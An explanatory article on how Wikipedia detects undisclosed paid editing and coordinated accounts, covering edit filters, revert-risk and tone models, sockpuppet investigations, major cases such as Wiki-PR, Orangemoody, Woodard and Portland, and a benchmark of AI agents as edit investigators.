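Someone still has to bring the case, as a competitor did in Munich. Competitors are well placed to notice a rival's flattering article and have a commercial reason to object, but they would also need to show who wrote it, which is often the hardest part.

### Proof and privacy

An editor who finds proof outside Wikipedia that someone is paid to edit, such as a staff profile or an invoice, generally may not post it on the site. Wikipedia's harassment policy prohibits revealing contributors' identities against their wishes, and it takes precedence over the conflict of interest guideline. An editor may ask an account holder whether they have an undisclosed connection to a company's founder, but not whether they are the founder.

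Publishing editors' names could endanger those who edit articles about violent groups or repressive governments. Accusations can also be wrong, since two people may share a username on different sites, or a vendor may falsely claim that a respected Wikipedia editor works for it. And if volunteers could publish whatever they found about an editor, a company could do the same to someone who had added unwelcome facts to its article.

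Investigators argue in public from an account's edits and from what its owner has disclosed on Wikipedia. In the Tinucherian case, Smallbones and Soni point out that the administrator had himself referred to his LinkedIn page four times. He had also made an obscure declaration of a conflict of interest ten years earlier. Few covert editors disclose this much. Private evidence goes by email to a small group of trusted volunteers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the sender should include only the personal information the case requires.

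This arrangement protects identities but makes decisions harder to review. If one of these volunteers blocks an account because of a private document, most administrators cannot see the document when the account's owner appeals, and other editors have to trust that the evidence is sound. Under a change the Arbitration Committee made in April 2026, appeals now normally go through the public process, according to Wikipedia's *Administrators' newsletter/2026/5* (2026). However, an administrator who lifts or loosens such a block without consent from the committee or someone with access to the evidence risks losing administrator rights.

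### Ban it, ease it or ignore it

Editors rejected several proposals to restrict paid editing in 2013, including one called "No paid advocacy". The case for a ban applies even to well-written paid work. In the discussion below Beutler's article, the volunteer Widefox argued that even flawless paid work skews the encyclopedia, because it adds coverage of subjects with money and then draws unpaid reviewers towards the same subjects. Volunteers who check a sensor company's request have less time to work on a neglected river or poet. On this view, the client benefits from the volunteers' unpaid work as well as the work it pays for.

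That argument explains well where volunteers' time goes, but a ban would not necessarily save that time. Covert editors already break the rules, and volunteers would still have to find them. Paid editors who now disclose their work would have to stop or hide it. A broad ban would also prohibit work the community welcomes, such as that of Wikipedians in residence, whom museums and libraries may pay to improve coverage without promoting the institution. DGG, another volunteer in the discussion, saw no real solution short of ending anonymous editing in some fields, but did not propose it.

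Beutler wants to make the honest route easier. In 2019 he counted about a dozen pages where someone might start looking for advice, and proposed replacing the process with something closer to a customer feedback form that asks for the problem, a suggested correction and journalistic sources. He compared the situation to illegal file-sharing, which shrank when iTunes and Spotify offered a reliable alternative. He sells help with edit requests, so he has an interest in the route's success, although a simple form might also lose him clients.

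The comparison is imperfect because Spotify can offer its catalogue to anyone who pays, whereas Wikipedia has to turn most companies away. A better request form would help a firm whose article gives the wrong founding year, but not a firm that wants an article it does not qualify for. It would also give the same volunteers more requests to read. Beutler suggested that companies might pay for a fair and timely hearing, and the editor SJ wanted some of the industry's money to support reviewing tools and work on neutrality. Either could relieve the labour shortage, though a fee for faster review would give wealthy subjects another advantage.

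Others would judge the text rather than its author. Wikipedia's *Conflict of interest limit*, another proposal that failed in 2013, would have had editors scrutinise changes made by someone with a declared financial interest without commenting on the person. This approach protects privacy and avoids penalising people for disclosing a conflict. It works well when a reviewer can check a sentence against its source. DGG observed that people with a conflict can write acceptable articles about academic journals, where the format is standard and the test of notability is clear.

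Checking a draft's sources works less well when the problem is something the author left out. If a marketing manager writes about her company's sensors and omits a report that they give false readings after rain, a reviewer who knows where she works has a reason to search for it, while a reviewer who doesn't know may check her footnotes, find them sound and accept the draft.

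## How edits and new pages are checked

Someone has to notice an edit before they can apply a sourcing or disclosure rule to it. On the English Wikipedia, software checks edits as they arrive, and volunteers look at edits that the software flags, that relate to their interests, or that they find by chance. Software would be the first to check the edit in which the founder called her water-filter firm "widely regarded as the region's leading maker".

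### Filters and ClueBot NG

The edit filter checks an edit after an editor presses save and before the edit appears. It applies rules written by trusted volunteers, each combining conditions about the account, the page and the change. One rule might match any account with fewer than ten edits that deletes most of an article. Each rule gives a yes-or-no result rather than a score. When an edit matches, the software logs it for later inspection, tags it, warns the editor or refuses to save it, depending on the rule. The filter can also revoke the "autoconfirmed" status that lets an account create articles. According to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on a Free University of Berlin server, editors can report a wrong refusal.

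Volunteers usually test a new rule without enforcing it at first, and review what it would have caught. A rule still needs a recurring pattern to match, such as an insult or a web address. The phrase "widely regarded as" is unsuitable because thousands of legitimate articles contain it.

ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers have run since 2010, checks the edit next and can revert it within seconds without human approval. It uses how often the added words have appeared in vandalism and in good edits, statistics such as the proportion of capital letters, and the account's history. A neural network trained on edits that people sorted by hand combines these into a score between 0 and 1.

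The bot's maintainers set its threshold by first deciding what share of good edits they would let it revert, which is at most 0.1 percent. They say it catches about 40 percent of vandalism at that setting. An older, looser setting caught about 55 percent, but the maintainers chose the stricter one to avoid driving away newcomers. These figures date from 2016 or earlier, so the bot's current performance may differ.

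### Models that score the risk of a revert

Wikimedia's risk models leave the decision about each edit to people. English Wikipedia received about 142,000 edits a day, far more than patrollers could read, according to *ORES* (2019), a paper on the Wikimedia scoring service of that name. The service scored each edit using lists of bad and informal words, along with data about the page, the change and the user.

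*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor that covers 47 languages with one model. Language models first read the page title and the sentences that the editor inserted, removed or changed, and estimate how likely each is to lead to a revert. A second program then combines those estimates with the change in length, counts of altered words, references, tables and images, the language, and the user's status. It uses 137 such features in all to calculate the probability that someone will revert the edit.

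The researchers trained the new model on 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on about a million from the following week, of which editors had reverted 7 percent. Their main measure was the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen reverted edit higher than a randomly chosen surviving one. This was 88 percent for the new model and 84 percent for ORES. At a threshold that caught three quarters of the reverted edits, 28 percent of the edits the new model flagged had been reverted, compared with 22 percent for ORES.

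Much of that performance comes from knowing who is editing. A crude rule that flags every edit made without an account and no others scored 75 percent on the same main measure, and anonymity was the new model's most influential feature. Editors reverted anonymous edits about eight times as often as those of registered users. ORES exaggerated the difference, flagging anonymous edits 20 times as often, while the new model flagged them 9.5 times as often. The founder can therefore remove the strongest single warning sign by opening an account.

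Patrollers can set the threshold to suit the time they have, but they need a low one to see nearly all the damage. The Wikimedia Foundation's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives an example from an older English model. To catch at least 90 percent of damaging edits, patrollers would have to inspect every edit that scored above 0.148, or 26 percent of all edits.

### Ten thousand edits

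Suppose 10,000 edits arrive and 5 percent of them, or 500, are damaging. That is close to the real rate. *HelloFresh* (2024), a test of language models on Wikipedia edits and notes from the social network X, counted about 7 million edits in January 2024, of which editors reverted 300,000, or 4.3 percent. The true share of damaging edits could be higher, because some damage goes unnoticed, or lower, because editors also revert good edits.

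The table applies the published rates to these edits. The ClueBot NG row assumes that its rate for vandalism holds for all damage, which makes the bot look more accurate than it is. In the other two rows, the new model flags roughly 14.5 percent of good edits and ORES roughly 20 percent, as calculated from the results that Trokhymovych and colleagues reported.

| Check | Damaging edits caught | Damaging edits missed | Good edits flagged |
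|---|---|---|---|
| ClueBot NG, allowed 0.1% false positives | 200 | 300 | 9 or 10 |
| Revert-risk model of 2023, set to catch 75% | 375 | 125 | about 1,380 |
| ORES, set to catch 75% | 375 | 125 | about 1,900 |

ClueBot NG would be correct in about 95 percent of its reverts but would leave most of the damage in place. The 2023 model would find nearly twice as much damage, but patrollers would have to review about 1,750 edits, almost four in five of which would be fine. A bot that reverted everything the model flagged at that setting would undo about 1,380 good edits to remove 375 bad ones. Good edits outnumber damaging ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces many false alarms.

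The totals also don't show what kind of damage each check misses. If 50 of the 500 damaging edits are careful promotion and the other 450 are obscenities, deletions and nonsense, ClueBot NG could miss all 50 and still match its published catch rate of 40 percent.

Such a pattern is likely because, on most of the features the models use, the founder's polite, cited sentence from a registered account resembles the work of a conscientious newcomer. A hired editor with a thousand harmless edits would look even more trustworthy. None of these models checks whether the trade magazine supports the sentence or whether a chatbot wrote the sentence.

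The 2023 model's training labels add to the problem. Its developers labelled an edit as bad if someone had reverted it and as good if nobody had, so a promotional sentence that patrollers missed in early 2022 went into the training data as a good edit. A model trained this way can become very quick at finding the kinds of bad edits patrollers already recognise, but it has little chance to learn the kinds they overlook.

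### Patrollers, watchlists and locked pages

Recent-changes patrollers watch the public stream of new edits, usually with a tool that sorts edits by risk score or picks out those from new accounts. According to *ORES*, patrollers and software together revert most damaging edits within seconds. But the English edition has no way for a patroller to mark a change to an existing article as checked. Several people may therefore check the same suspicious edit while a less obvious one gets missed, and there is no record of whether a patroller approved an edit or nobody opened it.

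Watchlists bring in people who know the subject. Someone who follows the article on household water filters may remember that a different firm has the largest share of the market, which no risk score takes into account. The site doesn't publish exact watcher counts for pages with fewer than 30, and only administrators can see the list of unwatched pages, because vandals would find it useful. The counts include some people who stopped editing years ago.

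When a page attracts more bad edits than people can easily revert, an administrator can protect it. Semi-protection stops unregistered users and very new accounts from editing. Extended confirmed protection requires an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits, and full protection lets only administrators edit. *List of edit wars on Wikipedia* describes how a dispute over the definition of a recession died down in July 2022 after administrators locked out new users and editors agreed on wording that covered several definitions. In 2024, administrators put the article on Yasuke, an African who served a Japanese warlord in the 16th century, under extended confirmed protection after a video game made him a playable character.

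Protecting a page works when many people are disrupting it, but administrators aren't supposed to lock pages in advance, and one flattering sentence about a regional firm would never justify it. An experienced covert editor can also still edit any page that isn't fully protected.

### A test under pressure

In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied how these checks worked on US politicians' pages, some of the most closely watched on the site, during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a model's predictions of how likely edits were to be reverted, looked for abrupt shifts in editing patterns, and annotated more than 1,700 edits by hand.

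The number of edits and their predicted risk rose significantly around major political events. Republicans' pages, especially Donald Trump's, received substantially more edits, and riskier ones, than Democrats' pages. Editors and software dealt quickly with high-risk edits, but problem content with lower risk scores could stay for long periods. That fits the weakness in the models. However, predicted risk also depends on who is editing, so an influx of newcomers to a page could raise the predicted risk even if their edits were no worse.

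Overt misinformation was rare, appearing in about 1 percent of the annotated edits, or roughly 17. Biased language was more common among them than false facts, and Formisano and colleagues suggest that subtle manipulation is the greater challenge. The sample is too small to support detailed conclusions, and politicians' pages in an election year are not typical articles. But politicians' pages have far more watchers than a page about a water filter maker, so subtle bias that lasts on them will probably last at least as long on an obscure page.

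### Programs that look for promotional tone

If the general models miss polite promotion, a program trained only to detect promotion might do better. Wikipedia's editors have labelled many examples of puffed-up wording, which they call "peacock" language. De Kock and Vlachos (2022) used such labels to build WikiEvolve, a dataset with seven versions of each article from different points in its history, one with a promotional tone and six without. Because the subject stays the same, a program trained on the set is less likely to take a shortcut, such as treating every article about a company as an advertisement. Showing the program two versions at once during training improved the accuracy of all four designs the researchers tried.

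*It's All Relative* (2023) cites an accuracy of 74.1 percent for De Kock and Vlachos's model at ranking texts by promotional tone, a task the model was not trained for. The paper's own data consists of pairs of revisions from before and after an edit that tried to remove bias. Comparing two versions of one article is easier than judging a single text without knowing what a neutral version would look like, as patrollers must.

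Results on that harder task are weak. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025) reports on four models that judged whole articles, half of them promotional. The models were right 53 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The most accurate one caught 45 percent of the promotional articles, and 67 percent of the articles it flagged were promotional. Another caught 77 percent, but only 55 percent of the articles it flagged were promotional. On the live site, presumably far fewer than half of articles are promotional. If one in ten were, only about 18 percent of the articles flagged by the most accurate model would be promotional.

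Filtering edits with a simple list of peacock words wouldn't work either, because it would stop more than half of newcomers' contributions. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Tone Check*, 56 percent of the edits in which inexperienced editors add new content contain at least one of the listed words. Other editors revert 22 percent of those edits, compared with about 15 percent of edits without such words. The 78 percent that survive aren't all promotional, since a listed word can be harmless in context.

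The Foundation therefore uses its tone model to advise the writer. Tone Check runs while someone is editing and suggests a revision if a paragraph's wording seems promotional. The model takes the text and its language as input and returns a probability. The Wikimedia Foundation's *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal* (2025) gives a result of 0.882 for the phrase "this is a great example of work". The default threshold in the program's code, *ToneCheck.js*, is 0.8, so that phrase would bring up the prompt. Each edition can choose its own threshold. The Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request* lists 17 supported languages. Adding another takes about 1,000 labelled examples, partly because editions differ in what they count as biased.

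The Foundation tested the prompt on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions in September 2025, showing it to some editors and withholding it from a control group. Early results appear in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025):

- The prompt appeared in 125 of 1,377 published edits that added content, or 9 percent.
- In 57 percent of those 125, the writer dismissed at least one prompt.
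- Compared with similar edits in the control group, the revert rate was 5.3 percent lower on desktop computers and 19 percent lower on mobile devices.
- Where writers changed the wording in response, the revert rate was roughly half that of the control group.

These numbers cover two weeks, and the analyst wrote that many of them needed more data. The halved revert rate is also the least reliable sign of an effect, because people who take advice may write better edits anyway. The results were still good enough that the Wikimedia Foundation planned to turn the prompt on by default for inexperienced editors in those three editions in March 2026. It has since marked that step as finished, and a release to all editions is still to come.

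A related feature, Revise Tone, finds doubtful passages in existing articles and offers them to newcomers as tasks. It has been available to everyone on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese editions since July 2026. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* (2026), newcomers in the trial completed these tasks 38.7 percent more often than ordinary copyediting tasks, and the quality of their edits did not fall.

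The prompt helps well-meaning newcomers, but it also teaches the founder how to sound neutral. She can soften "the region's leading maker" until the prompt goes away, but the citation will still fail verification. A similar prompt asks newcomers to add a citation, and *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* found that it lowered the revert rate of new content by 8.6 percent. Neither trial shows how much of the drop in reverts came from better edits and how much from edits that only looked better to patrollers.

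### The route for a new article

New articles go through different checks. People with brand-new accounts have to submit a draft for review, as do people who disclose a conflict of interest. An account must be at least four days old and have ten edits before it can publish an article directly, but someone hiding a conflict of interest can meet that minimum within a week by correcting spelling.

Most new articles then enter the queue for new-page patrol. Volunteer reviewers with a record of sound judgement check the sources and tone, look for copying, and consider whether the subject seems notable. The site asks search engines not to list an article until a reviewer approves it. Editors who have written many good articles can receive "autopatrolled" status, which lets their new articles skip the queue. This saves reviewers a great deal of work, but it also makes these accounts valuable to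 anyone who sells articles. The 2023 revert-risk model does not help reviewers, because its developers left out edits that create pages.

A reviewer who thinks an article shouldn't exist has several ways to get it removed. An administrator can immediately delete blatant advertising or an article that gives no credible reason why its subject matters. In less obvious cases, an editor can propose deletion and wait seven days, but anyone, including the article's author, can cancel the proposal by objecting. Deleting the article then requires a public discussion, which normally lasts at least a week. Reviewers can also move a weak new article back to draft.

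Suppose a hired editor publishes an article about the soil-sensor company without disclosing the job, and cites its ten genuine but worthless press items. The article is not blatant advertising, because it has a flat tone and ten footnotes. If someone proposes deletion, the hired editor objects, which leaves only a deletion discussion. There, a volunteer has to open all ten items and explain why none of them counts, while the hired editor only had to collect the links.

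### Where checking thins out

The English edition has had around 40,000 editors a month who make at least five edits, or one for every 175 articles, and has about one administrator for every 9,000 articles. Most of these people write and don't patrol. The Signpost reported in January 2026 that new registrations had fallen from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the volume of edits rose 37 percent. Better software may have absorbed some of the extra work, but there are fewer newcomers who could become patrollers.

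Wikipedia has grown, but its volunteer corps has not, and the number of administrators has shrunk. Strict checking may be part of the reason. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* presents a researcher's analysis of two decades of moderation records, which found changes in moderation that seem to favour the quality of content at the expense of recruiting and keeping volunteers. If that is right, stricter checking can protect articles now but leave fewer people to check them later.

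On pages with few watchers, an edit that survives its first day may never be checked. Patrollers concentrate on the newest edits, and no later check is scheduled. A watcher may still notice the edit later, or a reader may recognize an error in it. Otherwise it stays in the article, and later editors tend to assume that someone has checked it.

Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, observes that people easily spot blatant changes, but that small ones gain credibility because people hardly notice them. His comment appears in the group's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) and concerns a London communications firm that had paid someone to alter articles for prominent clients.

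The weak point in checking new articles is the queue for review. A volunteer drive can shorten a queue quickly, as one did for drafts in 2025, but new-page patrol has a separate backlog that often runs to many thousands of articles. Reviewers tend to pick out the obviously good and the obviously bad, so a plausible company article with ten footnotes can wait for weeks. After 90 days, search engines can index the page even if nobody has reviewed it.

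## How networks of coordinated accounts are found

Patrollers judge edits one at a time, so someone else has to compare the accounts behind a coordinated campaign. On the English Wikipedia, volunteers do this mostly on a public page for sockpuppet investigations.

### From a suspicion to a clean-up

In the water-filter example, a second account restored the founder's sentence two days after a patroller reverted it. Anyone may disagree with a revert, so this was weak evidence that the accounts were connected. The patroller then checked both accounts' public contribution lists. She had grounds for a report because the second account had registered an hour after the revert, had edited nothing else, and misspelled "manufacturer" in its edit summaries the same way the first one did.

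According to Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases*, a report must show from edits or log entries that two or more accounts probably have the same operator and are breaking the policy on multiple accounts. It must show both because some people openly keep a second account for a legitimate purpose, such as running a bot. According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, volunteers do not investigate vague reports and, because of the backlog, deal fastest with short, clear ones.

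An administrator, or a volunteer clerk who helps run the investigations, then compares how the accounts behave. If doubt remains, they can ask for help from a CheckUser, one of a few dozen trusted volunteers who can see technical data such as IP addresses and browser details. CheckUsers look at this data only if there is already clear behavioural evidence, so an editor can't have an opponent in a dispute checked on a hunch. They report how likely the accounts are to be connected, and they may find other accounts that nobody had named.

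If the case is strong enough, an administrator blocks the accounts. Editors then review everything the accounts wrote, which can take longer than the investigation. They remove promotional or unsupported text and discount duplicate opinions in old discussions. Administrators can delete an article without discussion if its author was evading a block or ban and nobody else has contributed much to it. A network's early work is often the hardest to remove, because articles from before the first block need some other reason for deletion.

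All of this depends on somebody becoming suspicious. In August 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation's developers began work on software that shows CheckUsers suspicious accounts nobody has reported, and they have since finished it (*Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*, 2025). The project's public record has no figures on how often the suggestions are right, and one developer preferred not to discuss some of the tool's limitations in public.

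### What the evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share phrases, subjects and timing | They have one operator or follow the same instructions | Whether they belong to one person, several colleagues or a group of fans |
| Accounts share an IP address and type of device | They used the same connection, and perhaps the same machine | Whether one person used it, since offices, schools and households share connections |
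| Accounts use different IP addresses | Very little | Whether one person travelled or used a proxy, a relay that hides the user's own address |
| An invoice, advertisement or former employee's account | Somebody paid for the work | Which accounts did it, unless the details match particular edits |

A case becomes convincing when different kinds of evidence support it. Two accounts on one university network could belong to any two of thousands of students, but if both are also used only to defend the same sensor company, coincidence is unlikely. They could still belong to two employees, but editors generally treat colleagues who act together on instructions much like one person with two accounts, because the effect on a discussion is the same.

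Neither behaviour nor technical data shows who paid. Volunteers can therefore shut down a network without learning who its clients were.

### Temporary accounts

Until November 2025, Wikipedia published the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's 2021 guide *How to Investigate Wikipedia* lists these addresses among the public information that makes the site simple to investigate. An outsider could use them to see that several anonymous edits praising one company came from the same city or from the company's own network.

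On 4 November 2025, the English Wikipedia replaced the IP addresses shown for logged-out editors with temporary accounts, which have automatic names such as "~2025-01234-78". More than a thousand other Wikimedia sites had already made the change, according to *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025). The change is meant to protect contributors, including those who might face political persecution for what they write. A temporary account lasts up to 90 days and depends on a cookie in one browser, so a person who switches devices gets a new account. The software limits how many temporary accounts one IP address can create in a day.

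Administrators who accept the access policy can still see the IP addresses, and so can editors who request and receive a special viewing right, The Signpost reported. They can also list all temporary accounts that have used an address. They may say publicly that two temporary accounts share an address if they reasonably believe it necessary, but they generally may not publish the address itself. CheckUsers generally won't publicly link a named account to a temporary one, because that would in effect reveal the named user's address to everyone with the viewing right, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page. In December 2025 the Foundation tightened the safeguards on disclosure without changing who has access (Sifaoui, 2025, *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*).

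The change seems to have caused little immediate disruption. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before the change with the 30 days after on four large sites, including the English Wikipedia. It found no significant change in the number of edits, registrations or blocks, although a smaller share of the blocks applied to IP addresses. But those totals don't measure whether volunteers now miss more networks, and a month is too short to tell.

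Temporary accounts may hinder long investigations more. Wikimedia stores the IP address behind a temporary account's edit for only 90 days, whereas the old public addresses remain in the revision history indefinitely. A volunteer investigating a slow campaign years later will have less evidence.

### Wiki-PR and Orangemoody

An investigation that volunteers began in 2012 exposed Wiki-PR, the company that sold work on several thousand articles. The volunteers called the network Morning277, after one of its accounts. *Extensive Network of Clandestine Paid Advocacy Exposed* (Price, 2013) quotes a Daily Dot report on how they recognised paid work. The edits were promotional, and their subjects were mostly small companies, many in Silicon Valley. It is hard to think why anyone would promote so many unrelated companies without being paid.

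By October 2013 volunteers had blocked more than 250 accounts. Editors also banned the company. They could not delete every article it had worked on, because it had edited or maintained some of them rather than creating them.

The Orangemoody network, named after the first account editors found, was more predatory. Its operators looked for people whose drafts Wikipedia's reviewers had declined, then offered to get the text published for a fee. They also charged businesses and artists to "protect" articles, according to ThinkProgress' *Wikipedia Editors Uncover Extortion Scam And Extensive Cybercrime Syndicate*.

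Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts for dishonest editing in 2015, and editors deleted 210 articles the accounts had created, according to Price (2015), *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*. Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015), whose title appears to transpose two digits, reports that CheckUsers found evidence of activity between April and August 2015 and suspected it had begun earlier. CheckUsers can see only about three months of technical data, which may be why they could not date the start more precisely.

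The deletions also removed articles whose subjects had paid for them, and some of those people may have believed they were hiring a legitimate service. Anyone who had paid for protection lost both the money and the article.

### One artist in 335 languages

In late 2024, David Woodard, a fairly obscure American artist and composer, had articles in more language editions of Wikipedia than any other subject, including the United States. In *The article in the most languages*, published by The Signpost in August 2025, the volunteer Grnrchst traced how this had happened. Grnrchst found that established editors had independently created only six of the 335 articles.

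An account called Swmmng created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages between August 2017 and March 2019, or about one every six days. Most were very short and probably machine-translated. From December 2021 to June 2025, another 183 accounts each created one article about him in a different language edition. They followed almost the same routine: each made dozens of minor edits to unrelated pages before and after creating the article, then stopped editing. Anonymous editors created most of the remaining articles, often through proxies.

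Each of the 183 accounts, viewed separately, looked like a newcomer who had written one article. An editor of the edition in Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi and Zambia, described the hope and joy they felt at seeing a small community gain another native editor, before they found out that the account was part of the campaign.

Grnrchst worked from public evidence, including creation dates, edit summaries and the locations of IP addresses. Small changes also helped, such as the addition of Woodard's middle name, which appeared in new articles in 2023 and which anonymous editors and single-purpose accounts added to dozens of older ones over the following months. On the English edition alone, his name appeared in at least 93 other articles, including the one on pliers. Grnrchst estimated that the campaign had used as many as 200 accounts over more than a decade.

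A sockpuppet investigation later confirmed the links between the main accounts. Grnrchst concluded that Woodard or someone close to him ran the network, partly because of photographs that seemed to come from his immediate circle. That inference is reasonable, but confirming that accounts are linked doesn't identify who used them.

After Grnrchst posted a preliminary report, stewards (volunteers who can act across all Wikimedia sites) deleted 235 articles from smaller editions that lacked the people to deal with them, and blocked the single-purpose accounts they found. The remaining editions made their own decisions. Within about a month of the full report on 30 June 2025, another 80 articles had been removed, leaving 20. Some communities chose to improve their article instead, and a few editors criticised the report.

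### Portland Communications

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a nonprofit British newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to change Wikipedia articles for clients without disclosing it. The edits dated from 2016 to 2024. The clients included Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and AGRA, a billion-dollar agricultural programme in Africa.

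TBIJ based its report on six former employees who had been involved in some of the work, and spent months winning their trust. They said Portland used an intermediary because it had already been caught editing Wikipedia. Reporters compared what the employees said with the revision histories and found that editors had qualified criticism of Qatar or buried it beneath more favourable material, and had obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen.

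TBIJ linked the work to a network of 26 accounts. Wikipedia's volunteers had already banned the network on suspicion of paid editing, according to *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has been critical of AGRA. The group also reports that editors reversed the changes to AGRA's article, which had removed criticism and independent evaluations. The former employees named the firm they said was behind the accounts.

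Portland denies the allegations. According to The Jerusalem Post, it told The Guardian that it had no relationship with the firm mentioned and strictly followed every platform's guidelines. Anyone can check the edits themselves, but the link to Portland depends mainly on what the former employees told reporters.

In March 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a post on X that cited the investigation as proof that Wikipedia is corrupt. TBIJ called this a complete distortion and repeated a line from the original story, that "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia". The ban on the 26 accounts partly supports that claim, since a firm that could edit freely would not need middlemen. But much of the reported work was moving, softening or removing true statements, which is easier than inserting false ones because it leaves no bad citation to check.

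### What set each discovery off

Orangemoody came closest to being discovered through the routine work of volunteers who look for linked accounts. Its known duration, about five months, was also the shortest. The Wiki-PR investigation also began with ordinary volunteer work, but tracing the accounts to the company took longer. Routine checks work best on large networks that are still active, because there are many accounts to compare and the technical data has not yet expired.

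The Woodard campaign lasted far longer, despite warnings. In March 2019 an editor asked Swmmng about the articles, and the burst of new ones stopped within days but resumed two years later. Editors of the Italian edition also noticed something irregular, deleted its article and kept it from returning, but this protected only one of more than 300 editions. Nobody connected these signs until the total number of articles became conspicuous. If the campaign had stopped at 50 languages, Woodard would not have topped the list, and Grnrchst might never have investigated.

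Portland's alleged role became public only because insiders talked. Former employees can reveal what comparing accounts cannot, such as who commissioned an edit and why. But they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and reporters have to find them first.

Volunteers can connect a seller to its accounts by posing as customers, which is quicker than waiting for a disgruntled employee to share inside information. French volunteers who did this closed more than 200 accounts in 2020 and believed that 80 belonged to several French-language public relations firms, according to The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020). The method works only on firms that accept business from strangers, and it requires volunteers to deceive people, which some may be unwilling to do.

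### Programs that look for linked accounts

Software could reduce the reliance on luck by searching for networks continuously. *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* (Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that detect both paid articles and the editors who write them. The programs use simple features, such as the number of categories an article has, the time between an editor's edits, and the share of those edits that change fewer than 10 bytes. The last was among the most useful, because paid editors often make about ten tiny edits to qualify to create articles.

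The study's examples of paid editors were 1,006 accounts from 23 past sockpuppet investigations and 98 more accounts that people had identified by hand. For comparison, the study used articles created in March 2019 by editors who had made fewer than 200 edits and who, after a manual check, did not seem to be paid.

Given a random paid article and a random ordinary one, the best program ranked the paid one as more suspicious 98.3 percent of the time. Its average precision, which reflects how many flagged articles are paid as the program flags more, was 0.913 out of 1. The program for editors scored 94 percent and 0.92 on the same two measures. Joshi and colleagues' method also beat ORES at finding paid articles, though ORES was designed to find damage in general.

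Bayer, in *Automatic detection of covert paid editing* (Wiki Workshop 2020), considered the results promising but warned that the program might have learned the habits of a few agencies. The examples came from networks that volunteers had already caught, and accounts from one network resemble each other. If a program trains on some of these accounts and is tested on the rest, it may recognise the network rather than paid editing in general. It would then do worse on agencies nobody has caught, where editors most need help.

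In a comment below the review, SmartSE, the volunteer who had compiled the dataset, reported that in an earlier check on unseen articles, the program had flagged half of them as paid work. Its scores at that time were similar to the published ones, though the researchers might have improved it since. If the program flagged 500 of 1,000 new articles and 50 of the 1,000 were paid work, at least 450 of its flags would be wrong.

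Another commenter, Bri, who had supplied some of the labelled data, still thought such a tool was worthwhile. Bri argued that less sophisticated operators create most of the work, so a program that caught them would leave experienced volunteers more time to deal with the professional ones. That is plausible, provided the program's mistakes don't use up the time it saves.

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, point out that earlier programs trained on several accounts from the same network, so the programs had already seen any attempt by the operator to vary their behaviour, whereas a real investigator starts with one suspect. To make the test more realistic, they trained a separate model for each case on the most active account's page titles and edit summaries, and tested whether it could pick out the other accounts' edits.

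One account's edit summaries contain very little text to learn from. Raszewski and De Kock used meta-learning to address this, which trains a general model on thousands of old cases so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. They collected 23,610 investigations, of which 13,549 had enough suitable edits. They used 12,194 of those for training and 1,355 for testing. Meta-learning significantly improved precision, the share of accusations that are correct, compared with a model trained in the usual way on all the old cases together.

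Even this test contains only networks that volunteers had confirmed. Wikipedia does not archive the cases of wrongly accused editors together, so Raszewski and De Kock could not measure how the program classifies them. For comparison, they used other editors of the same articles, aiming for an arbitrary ratio of two innocent edits to each sockpuppet edit. They also excluded about 43 percent of the investigations, many of which had too few edits.

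Another approach groups similar edits without using labels. In *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, tested this on 13,483 revisions by 1,988 editors to 49 pages related to Ukraine. The program found 176 clusters, but most reflected the page or topic rather than the editors' intentions, since people who care about the same subject write about the same things whether or not they are coordinated. The program was useful for finding accounts that made very similar edits, but it did not reliably separate legitimate editors from the rest.

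### AI agents as investigators

An AI agent that can open pages and follow links might investigate a case as a volunteer would, which these programs cannot do. To test this, Sakib, Haque and colleagues built a set of 750 tasks, including 300 on Wikipedia (*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, 2026). In each Wikipedia task, the agent sees a flagged edit to an obscure article and must approve it, flag it, revert it or pass it to someone else. The edit often looks fine at first, and the decisive evidence is in three or four other articles. Some tasks are false alarms, so an agent can't succeed by rejecting everything.

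The researchers tested eight models on a sample of 115 tasks, which also covered online shopping and Reddit. On the Wikipedia tasks, the models scored between 41 percent (Mistral Large) and 62 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with partial credit for decisions close to the right one. On tasks about coordinated editing, they averaged 10.2 percent. Choosing at random among the four actions would score at least 25 percent on average, so the misleading surface of these tasks seems to have led the models to wrong answers. However, the sample can only have included a few such tasks, and stronger models have come out since.

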